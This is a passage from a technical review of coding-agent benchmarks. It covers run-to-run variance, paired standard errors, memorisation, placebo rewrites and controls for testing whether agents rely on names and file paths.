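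Lin and colleagues argue that the main benefit is more consistent behaviour. They ran 50 issues from each benchmark ten times, and on Lite the standard deviation of the overall score fell from 4.3 points to 2.2. They deliberately included issues on which the plain and annotated versions disagreed, so the effect is probably smaller on a typical set. Their evidence that agents follow the links is weaker. The share of steps leading to something the agent had already seen mentioned rose from 17.8% to 23.6% on Lite, but the comments mention many more functions, so this share could rise even if the agent ignored the comments.

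The better localisation also led to more repairs. For the 80 Verified issues on which the two versions named different functions, the researchers gave each list to the same repair agent. It resolved 38 issues with the plain version's list, and those same 38 plus ten more with the other version's list, for a total of 48. Ten more fixes would raise the score on the whole benchmark by two percentage points.

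### Search tools for small models

*How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (Bellam, 2026) tested nine open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, with hypotheses and tests chosen before the main runs. Each model tried to find the code to change for 500 SWE-bench issues outside the Verified subset, five times per condition. In the basic condition, it could search text, read files and list folders. Other conditions added search by meaning, code graph tools, or both. The search by meaning ranks functions by how similar their embeddings (numerical representations of text) are to the query's. The graph tools let the model follow calls, imports and inheritance through the code.

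In a placebo condition, the model had all the same tools, but the new ones returned random functions from the repository. Eight of the nine models did better with the full set of real tools than with the placebo, so the gain came from the information the tools returned and not from having more tools to try. The random results made two of the small models do worse than they did with text search alone.

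With both search by meaning and the code graph, seven of the nine models more often found every function that needed changing, with statistically significant gains of 5.8 to 10.1 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, gained 2.6 points, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. Search by meaning produced most of the benefit. Adding the code graph to it significantly improved function-level accuracy only for Qwen3-14B.

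The small models gained partly because the new tools print function names in the format the answer requires, so the models could copy them. But all nine models also did better at naming the right files, where formatting matters much less.

Bellam then separated seeing the right code from using it. In a follow-up experiment, some runs began with a ready-made search result in which the right functions appeared among random ones. Others began with a similar result without the right functions. The last column gives the difference in success between the two:

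| Model | Success, text search | Success, all tools | Saw all the right functions, text search | Saw all the right functions, all tools | Gain from the ready-made result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.9% | 16.6% | 27% | 51% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 11.4% | 21.4% | 37% | 61% | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 63% | 70% | 21.4 points |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 14.6% | 22.6% | 48% | 68% | 10.8 points |
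| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.8% | 25.4% | 62% | 74% | 9.9 points |

Qwen3-32B gained little from the tools because it usually found the code without them. In a different scaffold, where it found the right code less often on its own, the tools raised its score by 10.2 points. The smaller Qwen models could have gained more from seeing the code, but they made less use of it when they saw it.

Exploration drift was supposed to capture this distinction, and here the evidence is direct. With text search alone, Qwen3-32B saw all the right functions in 63% of runs but named them all in only 28.9%, so in at least a third of runs it saw the full answer and didn't give it. These repositories were unmodified, so agents' failure to use what they have read is not specific to rewritten code. It may also be less common in the much stronger models that Li and colleagues tested.

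The two studies disagree somewhat about call and inheritance links. The links helped GPT-5.1-codex slightly when they were added as comments, but they added little as separate tools for small models that could already search by meaning. Lin and colleagues had no version with search by meaning and no placebo, such as comments listing random functions, so it isn't certain that the links themselves produced the gain in their study.

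Neither aid would clearly help in RepoMirage. A search by meaning would probably return the decoys along with the target, because they contain nearly the same code. Call links could in principle distinguish the target, since the program never uses a decoy, but CodeAnchor would probably miss the link to it. CodeAnchor records only links it can verify without running anything, and the wrapper builds the path to the real file when the program runs. `amber_quill_t7.py` would then look as unused as the decoys.

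## When is a drop larger than chance?

An agent can fail an issue that it solved on an earlier run, even if the repository hasn't changed, so some of the failures after a rewrite would have happened anyway. Before attributing a drop in solved issues to the rewrite, a researcher has to estimate how much of it could come from chance.

### The same agent on the same repository

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between runs by running 12 agent set-ups ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. The set-ups combined three open-weight models, two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The gap between a set-up's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical run is from the average, ranged from 0.7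 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

The scores varied even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model choose the most likely token every time. Part of the variation came from tiny rounding differences in the servers' calculations. In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One run then guessed a path and searched only that file. It was the right file, but the agent put its new method in the wrong place and failed. The other run searched the whole folder and solved the task. Chance can therefore affect whether an agent guesses a path or searches more widely, which is one of the habits the rewrites are meant to test.

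Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a comparison needs. If σ is the standard deviation of a run's score and d is the true difference, the number of complete runs needed on each side is about

n = 15.7 × (σ/d)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With σ at 1.5 points, a 5-point difference needs two runs, a 2-point difference needs nine, and a 1-point difference needs 36.

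### Variants differ in difficulty

Rewriting adds another source of randomness. One variant of Parcel might split the error message that an agent searches for, while another only reverses a comparison. An agent's performance could depend partly on which variant it happened to receive.

Mahmud and colleagues worked out how to divide a limited number of runs between these two sources. The agent's chance of resolving variant V is again p_V, and s² is the variance of p_V across variants. A single pass-or-fail run on variant V has variance p_V(1 − p_V), and v is the average of that variance over all variants. Suppose the experimenter has a total of R runs and makes K runs on each variant, which allows R/K variants.

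1. The success rate over K runs on one randomly chosen variant has variance s² + v/K. Extra runs reduce only the v/K part, because they can't make an unusually hard variant more typical.
2. Averaging over R/K independent variants divides this variance by R/K:

Var = (s² + v/K) ÷ (R/K) = (Ks² + v)/R

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the average. For example, the values R = 20, s² = 0.04 and v = 0.16 fit an agent that resolves about 72% of runs overall, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between variants.

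| Runs per variant (K) | Variants | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.048 | 0.22 |

With the same 20 runs, the error more than doubles if they all use one variant. Mahmud and colleagues used a new variant for every run, which is the most precise choice.

### What 20 runs can show about one issue

Error in the score on the original repository also adds to the error in the drop. If the agent above resolves the original issue in 90% of 20 runs, the standard error of the drop is √(0.09/20 + 0.20/20), or 12 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so only a drop of about 24 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

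Mahmud and colleagues report a similar threshold of roughly 25 points. In their 432 combinations of issue, model and scaffold, the 95% interval excluded zero in only 14, and at least two of those were improvements. Such an interval can wrongly exclude zero about 5% of the time, or in as many as 22 of the 432 cases, so the 14 results are weak evidence by themselves.

Across the full set of results, the agent did worse on the variants in 144 combinations and better in 79, with no change in the rest. If the rewrites made no difference, drops and gains should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The averages for each model and scaffold also suggest a real effect, with six of the 16 intervals excluding zero when chance alone should produce about one. The rewrites therefore did some harm overall, though the results don't reliably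 show which issues they affected.

Ranking agents on a single task is just as hard. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. Scores varied more between runs of a typical pairing than average scores did between pairings. Comparisons using three runs per pairing favoured the weaker pairing 28% to 44% of the time.

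### Standard errors for the larger drops

The May 2026 version of RepoMirage reports no repeated runs or confidence intervals, but we can make a rough estimate from the scores. If an agent resolves a share p of n issues in the original repositories and a share q in the rewritten ones, the standard error of the drop is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n]

For GPT-5, p is 0.65, q is 0.49 and n is 500, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Its 16-point drop is about five standard errors. Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about 5% of the time, and almost never produces a difference of five.

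The table applies the same formula to other results from Li and colleagues and from Chen and colleagues:

| Comparison | Drop in points | Standard error | Drop ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, all RepoMirage rewrites | 16.0 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all RepoMirage rewrites | 12.0 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.1, names changed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, names changed | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
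| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, definitions reordered | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.3 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest drop of the eight models in RepoMirage, and even that drop is about four standard errors. The losses from renaming are less certain, but the formula assumes each score comes from a single run, so it overstates the standard error if Chen and colleagues' scores are averages of three runs. The 0.8-point loss from reordering could easily be due to chance.

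Differences between the models' drops are much less certain than the drops themselves. GPT-5 lost four points more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the standard error of that difference is about 4.2 points because it combines the errors of four scores. These results therefore don't establish that GPT-5 is more sensitive to the rewrites.

### Comparing the same issues before and after

The formula does not account for the scores on the original and rewritten repositories coming from the same 500 issues. Using the same issues makes the comparison more precise, because an easy issue tends to raise both scores and a hard one tends to lower both. A paired analysis gains this precision because it is based on which issues' results changed.

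A small robustness check by Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentXploit*, shows the benefit. Their agent had to find a known flaw in a project's code. It attempted 20 tasks three times each, before and after a rewrite that renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved the relevant file. This gave 60 pairs of runs:

| | Succeeded after | Failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded before | 39 | 4 |
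| Failed before | 2 | 15 |

The number of successes fell from 43 to 41 out of 60, a drop of 3.3 points. Both versions gave the same result in 54 pairs, so only the other six can show a difference. In four of those, the agent succeeded only on the original, and in two, only on the rewrite. Six tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 69% of the time, so this is no evidence of a difference.

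If b pairs succeed only before the rewrite and c only after it, the standard error of the drop over n pairs is

SE = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] ÷ n

Here it is 4.1 points, compared with 8.4 from the unpaired formula. Pairing has halved the error without any extra runs.

Pairing would probably strengthen the result for GPT-5 too, but RepoMirage's published totals don't show how many issues went from solved to failed and how many went the other way. GPT-5's successes fell from 325 to 245. If, for example, it failed 110 issues it had previously solved and solved 30 it had previously failed, the paired standard error would be 2.3 points and the drop would be about seven standard errors.

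Pairing and repeated runs reduce different kinds of error, so they work well together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis did not show which was better. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. It rose to 3.5 standard errors when Wang also averaged each model's results over five successive stages of training, which smoothed out some of the randomness in its answers.

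### When no difference appears

A test may find no significant difference because it has too little data. In the check with 60 pairs, the 95% interval runs from a gain of about 5 points to a drop of about 11. The agent could have lost as much from the rewrite as GPT-5.1 lost from renaming, and the check would probably not have detected it. The researchers conclude that the agent depends little on names, comments and file locations, but 60 pairs are too few to establish this.

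To show that an agent is robust, a researcher has to rule out any loss large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the researcher sets a margin in advance and then tests whether the true difference lies inside it. This takes two tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin.

Drăgoi set the margin at 2.5 points and applied the test to each Java task separately, with about ten runs on each version. The scores were equivalent by this standard for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. On the remaining tasks, the runs varied too much to show either equivalence or a difference.

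The average standard deviation between runs of the same task was 3.6 points for Claude Code and 10.6 for Codex. If a task had a standard deviation of 10.6 points in both versions, the difference between two ten-run averages would have a standard error of 4.7 points, and the task would fail the test even if the averages were identical. At 3.6 points, it would still narrowly fail, so the tasks that passed must have had scores that varied less than average.

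An agent can get much worse while its score barely changes. Drăgoi's scores are shares of tests passed, so if an agent always fixed the original and never the renamed version, its score could fall by only two points, which is within the margin.

Drăgoi chose the margin because it was smaller than the variation between runs. A better basis would be the largest loss in resolved issues that a developer could ignore. He presents the agents' robustness as a practical observation rather than proof, and notes that even this experiment cost about $1,200 in model use and took more than 570 hours of computing time.

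### These issues or issues in general?

A drop can be well established for the issues in an experiment and still not generalize to other issues. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If both models always give the same answers, rerunning them would reproduce the gap exactly, but their order could easily reverse on another 100 questions.

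Mahmud and colleagues report fixed-population intervals for the average drops. These intervals describe only the issues tested, and estimate how much the drop might change if someone repeated the experiment on them. To calculate each interval, the researchers simulated 20 new runs for each issue at its observed success rate, on both the original and the variants, and worked out the average drop. They repeated this 20,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results.

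These intervals are probably a little too narrow. If an agent resolved an issue in all 20 runs, it also succeeds in every simulated run, although its true success rate may be below 100%. The study's intervals for individual issues use a different method that allows for this. They extend 16 points either way even when the agent succeeded in all 40 runs.

Generalising a drop to other issues adds much more uncertainty when a few issues cause most of it, as with Claude Opus 4.5's 6.7-point loss on SWE-bench Pro. If we treat the 26 issues as a sample from a larger set, a rough calculation gives a standard error of at least 2.4 points and a 95% interval of about 2 to 11 points, or wider.

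A fixed set of issues is enough to show that a rewrite can reduce an agent's success. Estimating how large a reduction a developer should expect requires many issues from many projects. Extra runs on the same few issues can't replace them because issues, like variants, differ in difficulty. Most of the tasks Drăgoi used came from Yasson, so more runs on them would mainly make the estimate for that one library more precise.

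The 3.1-point standard error for GPT-5 accounts for the choice of issues, but it is calculated as if all 500 were a random sample from the software we care about. Nearly half come from Django, and the drop could be larger or smaller in other kinds of project.

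## Does a drop show that the agent relied on surface cues?

When an agent resolves fewer issues after a rewrite, the drop shows that it relied on the removed cues only if the rewrite made no other difference to the agent. But a rewrite can also keep the model from recalling the project, add code to read, or make the repository look strange, and any of these could lower the score of an agent that understands code well.

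"Relied" can also mean either that the agent used a cue to guide its search or that it needed the cue to succeed. A drop is evidence that the agent needed the cue. In the Django task about `get_FOO_display()`, the agent took far longer with invented names but submitted the same patch, so it had used the original names without needing them.

### Good names are evidence

Human programmers follow surface cues too. *How programmers debug, revisited* studied 10 professional programmers as they debugged an open-source program. They talked far more about following "scent", meaning hints about where relevant code might be, than about hypotheses. *Can information foraging pick the fix* compared the text of over 200 bug reports and feature requests with the projects' source code. Similar wording narrowed down quite well which files developers had changed.

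If names are good evidence, removing them should make any reader do worse. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) distinguish the structure of code, which determines what a program does, from its names, which convey what it is for. They removed the names from a set of Python classes and asked models for summaries. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game when it had the original names, but without them it described updates to a grid line by line. Its average score for summarising classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 87.7 to 76.7. The four models tested lost an average of only about three points on solutions to programming-contest problems, where variable names are typically two characters long.

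Sometimes the structure doesn't show what the code is for. If Parcel's `total` became `v1`, the code would still compare `v1` with 60, but nothing in that line would show that the number is a price in euros.

Le and colleagues also asked the models to predict a program's output, which depends only on the structure. They used 37 complex classes and 96 contest solutions, with four kinds of new names. The table averages the four models' scores:

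| Names | Classes | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look almost alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Replacing names with strings that look almost alike caused the largest drops on both sets, far larger than those from misleading names. A model has to tell these strings apart to follow the program, so much of the drop may come from confusing one variable with another. A drop after renaming can therefore mean the new names are hard to read, even if the model didn't need the meaning of the old ones.

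Experiments on people give mixed results on how much names matter. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, 2013) reports five experiments in which students had to understand or tamper with two Java applications. Renaming identifiers hindered tampering more than adding opaque predicates did. Opaque predicates are conditions whose fixed outcome is hard to work out. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 undergraduates predicted the outputs of short functions. The students got 40.5% right with the original variable names, 1.8 points less with meaningless names and 2.4 points less with misleading ones. Scrambling the control flow lowered accuracy by 6.3 points. Students took 140 seconds on average with the original versions and about a minute longer with the altered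 ones.

Each version received only about 120 answers, so none of those differences in accuracy is clearly larger than chance could produce. The original versions also used the placeholder `myFunct` as the function name, so even they lacked what may have been the most helpful name. The students were shown the whole function, whereas those in the Java experiments had to find their way around an application, as a coding agent does.

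Using names is therefore not a sign of poor reasoning. But a drop caused by less informative names still matters in practice, because real projects often have bad names. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, nine professional developers read six methods from production code, with either the original variable names or single letters. For three of the methods, the original names gave no significant benefit because they were poor or misleading.

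Researchers could test whether agents depend on names more than people do by giving engineers the same issues in the same variants. If the engineers' success rate fell by a similar proportion, the agents' drop would mostly reflect how useful names are to anyone working on the code, rather than a weakness particular to agents. RepoMirage and SchrodingerRepo do not include this comparison.

### Memory of the original project

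Models can recall file paths and even fixes from SWE-bench Verified, and changing the names may prevent them from using what they remember. An agent that goes straight to a remembered path hasn't matched any words in the issue to names in the code. It would do worse on the rewritten benchmark, but a company could learn little from that drop about how the agent would behave in a private codebase.

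Le and colleagues found signs that names can trigger memorised answers. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model gave the old output. On the contest solutions, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with the look-alike names and 2 times with misleading ones. Llama 4 Maverick's counts, in the same order, were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on these programs.

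For coding agents, the main evidence is Chen and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini on 110 issues from the March 2026 batch of SWE-rebench, all of which postdate the model's release. Its resolve rate was 17.27% (19 issues) both before and after all four SchrodingerRepo changes. It used 22% more input tokens on the rewritten versions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the changes don't make issues intrinsically harder, so the 11.2-point drop on Verified must come from the loss of familiar cues.

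The test is too small to show this. If we treat each score as a single run, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2 × 0.1727 × 0.8273 ÷ 110) ≈ 5.1 points

The 95% interval therefore extends about 10 points either way. Comparing the two drops is also inconclusive, because the drop of 11.2 points on Verified and the drop of zero here differ by only about 1.9 standard errors.

The low starting score also makes a drop harder to detect. The model had already failed 91 of the 110 issues, so only the other 19 could show a loss. On Verified, the four changes reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by 24%. The same proportional loss on the newer issues would be four or five issues, or about 4 points, which is well inside the interval. A paired analysis would be more precise, but the paper doesn't report how many issues changed from solved to failed or the reverse. Even if only five had changed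 in each direction, the interval would still be almost 6 points either way.

New issues may also come from familiar projects. *SWE-rebench* (2025) compares each issue's date with the model's release date, which guards against memory of the fix. But the repository may have been public for years, so the model could still know its file names. Chen and colleagues say the extra work was greater in older and more widely used repositories, as the memory explanation predicts, but they give no figures.

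A better test would use code the model has never seen and an agent that resolves a reasonable share of the issues. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) comes closer because it has original tasks in unfamiliar codebases and keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private. But if an agent resolved half of 100 tasks, one run on each version would leave an interval of about 14 points either side of the measured drop. Researchers would need repeated runs or several such benchmarks to narrow it.

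### More work under the same limits

An agent may also fail because a rewritten repository takes longer to understand. This partly reflects reliance on a shortcut, since an agent that loses the shortcut has to do more work. But some rewrites add work that the original never required, such as reading RepoMirage's JSON files, proxies and decoys.

The 250-step limit in RepoMirage and SchrodingerRepo probably stopped few runs, but the Django run with invented names came close, at 217 actions. Neither study reports how many runs reached the limit. Rerunning the agents on both versions with a limit of 500 steps would show whether the limit caused part of the drop.

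Even if the agent is allowed more steps, a longer run gives the model more text to keep track of and more chances to damage a good fix. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 914 failed runs on ordinary repositories in which the agent had edited the right functions. In 97 of them, the agent had written something close to the gold patch and later overwritten or corrupted it. In five, the earlier edit was identical to the gold patch. If longer searches make agents more likely to do this, a rewrite could lower the score without preventing the agent from finding or understanding the code.

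### Code that looks tampered with

RepoMirage's variants look artificial. In its summary of the Django forms task, GPT-5 described some of the imports as "obfuscated/proxy modules". Li and colleagues say that they designed the rewrites to test reasoning about the repository "rather than evaluating robustness to code obfuscation". But an agent that reads `from proxy_4n108 import dep_ko4r22 as _lll_reit` may still treat it as obfuscated code. It could waste steps on the proxies or mistake them for the bug, as some agents did with Mahmud and colleagues' much milder rewrites.

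Agents did better when the structural hint told them about the tampering, so knowing about it doesn't seem to hurt performance by itself. But the hint also explained the scheme, so this result can't show how an agent reacts when it notices something odd and has no explanation.

A placebo rewrite would settle the matter. The researchers would apply the same changes to files that have nothing to do with the issue and leave the target files alone. In Parcel, they could rename `checkout.py` and `zones.py`, with wrappers and decoys, and keep `rates.py` as it was. Let s₀ be the resolve rate in the original repositories, s₁ the rate with only irrelevant files rewritten, and s₂ the rate with the target files rewritten too. The total drop then has two parts:

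s₀ − s₂ = (s₀ − s₁) + (s₁ − s₂)

The first part of the drop comes from having strange code around the target files, and the second comes from changing the target files as well. If GPT-5's 16-point drop split into 10 points for the first part and 6 for the second, losing cues to the target could account for at most 6 points.

The irrelevant files have to be ones the agent is likely to see, such as files that agents opened but did not edit in the original repository. Bellam took similar care in the experiment with ready-made search results. Both versions had ten lines, and the placebo put random definitions in the positions where the right ones would have been.

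### Where RepoMirage makes its changes

RepoMirage's proxy chains can't test whether agents follow links between project files, because they reroute only imports that lead out of the project. Li and colleagues also make these changes inside the target files, which an agent normally reads only after finding them. For example, an agent investigating a wrong postage charge might start in `checkout.py` and follow `from parcel.rates import postage` to the target file. The chains leave that line unchanged, and the agent sees `from proxy_a41 import dep_q8 as _vx` only after opening the target file.

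To test whether agents follow the project's structure, researchers would have to reroute its internal imports along the path from the symptom to the bug. If the fault were in Parcel's `surcharge` function, the chain could begin and end like this:

```python
# parcel/rates.py
from proxy_k30 import dep_m7 as surcharge

# the last file in the chain
from parcel.zones import surcharge as dep_m7
```

The last line gives the module's full name, so it avoids the problem with relative imports. An agent could still bypass the import chain by searching for `def surcharge`, so the researchers would have to rename the function too, or record whether each agent searched or followed the imports.

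The concentration of changes around the target causes a different problem, because it may reveal where the target is. In RepoMirage, ordinary project files don't import the proxies, so an agent could run this command:

```
grep -rl "from proxy_" .
```

In Parcel, the search would list `amber_quill_t7.py`, the two decoys and six of the proxy files. In a repository with thousands of files, the same search would leave only a few candidates, and the agent could use the wrapper to identify the real one without reading the issue.

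Any agent that noticed this pattern would lose fewer points than its reliance on the missing cues should cause, while the clutter and decoys would make other agents lose more. We can't tell which effect is larger, so the average drop of 17 points could overstate or understate reliance on cues. Applying the rewrites evenly across the repository would remove this pattern. SchrodingerRepo's renaming is already applied evenly, and its more local changes, such as reordering functions, don't look suspicious.

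### Finding the file or fixing it

A rewrite can also make the edit itself harder. RepoMirage's new labels for imported modules may do this, and so could SchrodingerRepo's translator, which reverses only substitutions it has already made during the run. If the agent guessed an invented name it had not yet seen, the translator would leave that name unchanged, and the code could refer to something that doesn't exist.

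Most of DeepSeek-v4-Flash's extra actions were exploration, which suggests that it didn't often have trouble with editing. But a translation error that the agent didn't detect would add no actions. A simple check is to convert each gold patch into the invented names, apply it through the translator and run the official tests. This involves no model, so any failure must come from the experimental set-up.

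For RepoMirage, the most useful missing figure is how often failed runs edited a decoy. Consider three ways to fail Parcel's 60-euro issue:

- The agent never finds `amber_quill_t7.py`.
- It makes the right change, from `>` to `>=`, in a decoy.
- It edits the real file but breaks something else.

Only the first two are localisation failures, and the second has more to do with the decoys than with the lost file name. Li and colleagues report all three as unresolved.

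Kim and colleagues show how to separate such cases. They compare the files and functions in each failed run with those in the gold patch, then assign the run to the first stage at which it went wrong. GPT-5 had 163 failures that they could classify on the original SWE-bench Verified, using SWE-agent:

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The agent opened fewer than half of the target files | 6.7% |
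| It opened them but saw fewer than half of the functions to change | 4.3% |
| It saw those functions but edited fewer than half of them | 20.9% |
| It edited at least half of them, but the patch failed | 68.1% |

GPT-5 failed 175 issues in RepoMirage's original repositories and 255 in the rewritten ones. If the shares in the table applied to the original repositories, the agent would have failed to open the target files in about 12 of the 175. If it also failed to open them in all 80 extra failures, that number would rise to about 92, which would be strong evidence that the rewrites had hidden the files. If most of the 80 belonged in the table's last row, the agent would still have been finding the code but failing to repair it.

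The split between localisation and editing failures varies widely, so researchers have to measure it in their own experiment. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found that agents identified the right files in 72% to 81% of failed runs on SWE-bench. *LoLBench* (2026), which has longer tasks in large systems, divided one unit of blame for each failure among the possible causes. Localisation received more blame than editing, with an average of 30.9 units against 25.3 across 28 agents. With the same models, localisation received 7.2 to 13.1 more units under mini-SWE-agent than under Claude Code. RepoMirage and SchrodingerRepo both use mini-SWE-agent, so their drops may partly reflect how hard it is to find code with only a command line.

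Researchers could also test the repair alone by telling the agent which file to edit in both the original and the rewritten repository, much as Jimenez and colleagues did in their "oracle" setting. Any remaining drop would have to come from something other than finding the file.

### When the score doesn't fall

An unchanged score doesn't prove that the agent understands the code, because every rewrite leaves some cues in place. RepoMirage keeps function names, CodeCocoon keeps the names of test classes, and SchrodingerRepo's translated issues still share words with the code.

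Cues can also substitute for each other. Suppose an agent can find Parcel's postage code from either the file name or the function name. Tests that remove only one name at a time would show no drop, even though the agent couldn't find the code if both were removed. Experiments on human programmers face a similar risk. Feitelson, who works on program comprehension, warns that participants may find shortcuts and complete a task without understanding the code.

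Researchers can test whether an agent uses a cue by making the cue point to the wrong place. They could swap the names of `rates.py` and `zones.py`, update the imports to match, and use a report that describes the overcharge without naming a module. An agent that relies on file names would open `rates.py` first and find only the surcharges for each country.

Opening that file would be reasonable, so the agent's next step matters more. If the agent sees the mismatch and moves on, it used the name as a starting point and checked it. If it tries to fix the surcharge code, it trusted the name over the contents. This experiment would measure how easily a false name misleads an agent, not how much worse the agent does when a name is merely absent.

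### Asking a question that requires reasoning

Researchers can also test reasoning about a repository without inferring it from a drop in bug fixing. Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, do this with RepoReason, a benchmark unrelated to RepoMirage. They take a test from a Python project, hide the expected value in one of its checks, and ask an agent to fill it in. A task for Parcel could look like this:

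```python
def test_two_orders():
    first = postage(45, "2.3 kg", "FR")
    second = postage(75, "8 kg", "FR")
    assert first + second == ???
```

To answer, the agent has to find `postage`, notice that it rounds 2.3 kg up to 3 and drops the fee per kilo above 60 euros, then look up the French surcharge in `zones.py`. The agent can read files but can't edit them or run the program.

The agent might remember the answer to a published test, so Li, Su and Lyu use a language model to change the test's inputs, names and structure while keeping the same sequence of calls to the project. They then run the new test and record the result as the correct answer. The benchmark has 2,492 tasks from seven projects, including 1,000 from SymPy.

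| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 80.3% | 66.8% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 61.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.9% | 75.9% | 53.9% | 30.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 54.7% | 69.4% | 51.8% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50.6% | 61.4% | 49.2% | 35.5% |

GPT-5.2 assigned the difficulty levels, although it was also one of the models tested. The models did worse when an answer depended on many separate pieces of information, but the correlation was fairly weak, between −0.16 and −0.23. In a task from NetworkX, a library for analysing graphs, an agent listed the paths between points correctly but failed to apply the test's limit of two steps.

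DeepSeek scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% on the changed ones. Li, Su and Lyu attribute the drop to memory and report that the model passed the original but failed the changed version in 10.7% of cases. That figure and the two scores can't describe the same set of tasks, because a drop of 12.2 points requires at least 12.2% of answers to go from right to wrong. The new inputs may also be harder to calculate with, so memory may not explain the whole drop.

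RepoReason comes closer than a resolve rate to measuring whether an agent can trace what a program does, because a correct answer usually requires a calculation as well as finding the right file. But the project's own files keep their names, so surface cues can still lead the agent to the code. In practice, an agent could also run the test, so one that scores low on RepoReason isn't necessarily bad at fixing bugs. Researchers could combine the two approaches by asking agents RepoReason's questions about rewritten repositories.

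### A control for each explanation

Each explanation predicts a different result in at least one further experiment. The last row applies when a rewrite causes no drop.

| Explanation | Control | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The new names give less information | Equally informative new names, such as close synonyms | The drop mostly disappears |
| Any reader would lose as much | Human engineers working on the same variants | Engineers lose a similar share of their successes |
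| The agent remembered the original project | The same rewrite in unseen repositories | There is little or no drop, from a similar starting score |
| The agent ran out of steps | A larger step limit for both versions | The drop shrinks |
| Strange code distracted the agent | The same rewrite on irrelevant files | The score falls about as much as when the target files change |
| The rewrite made editing harder | The agent learns which file to edit in both versions | Most of the drop remains |
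| The agent doesn't use file names | Names that point to the wrong file | The agent opens and edits the right file as often as before |
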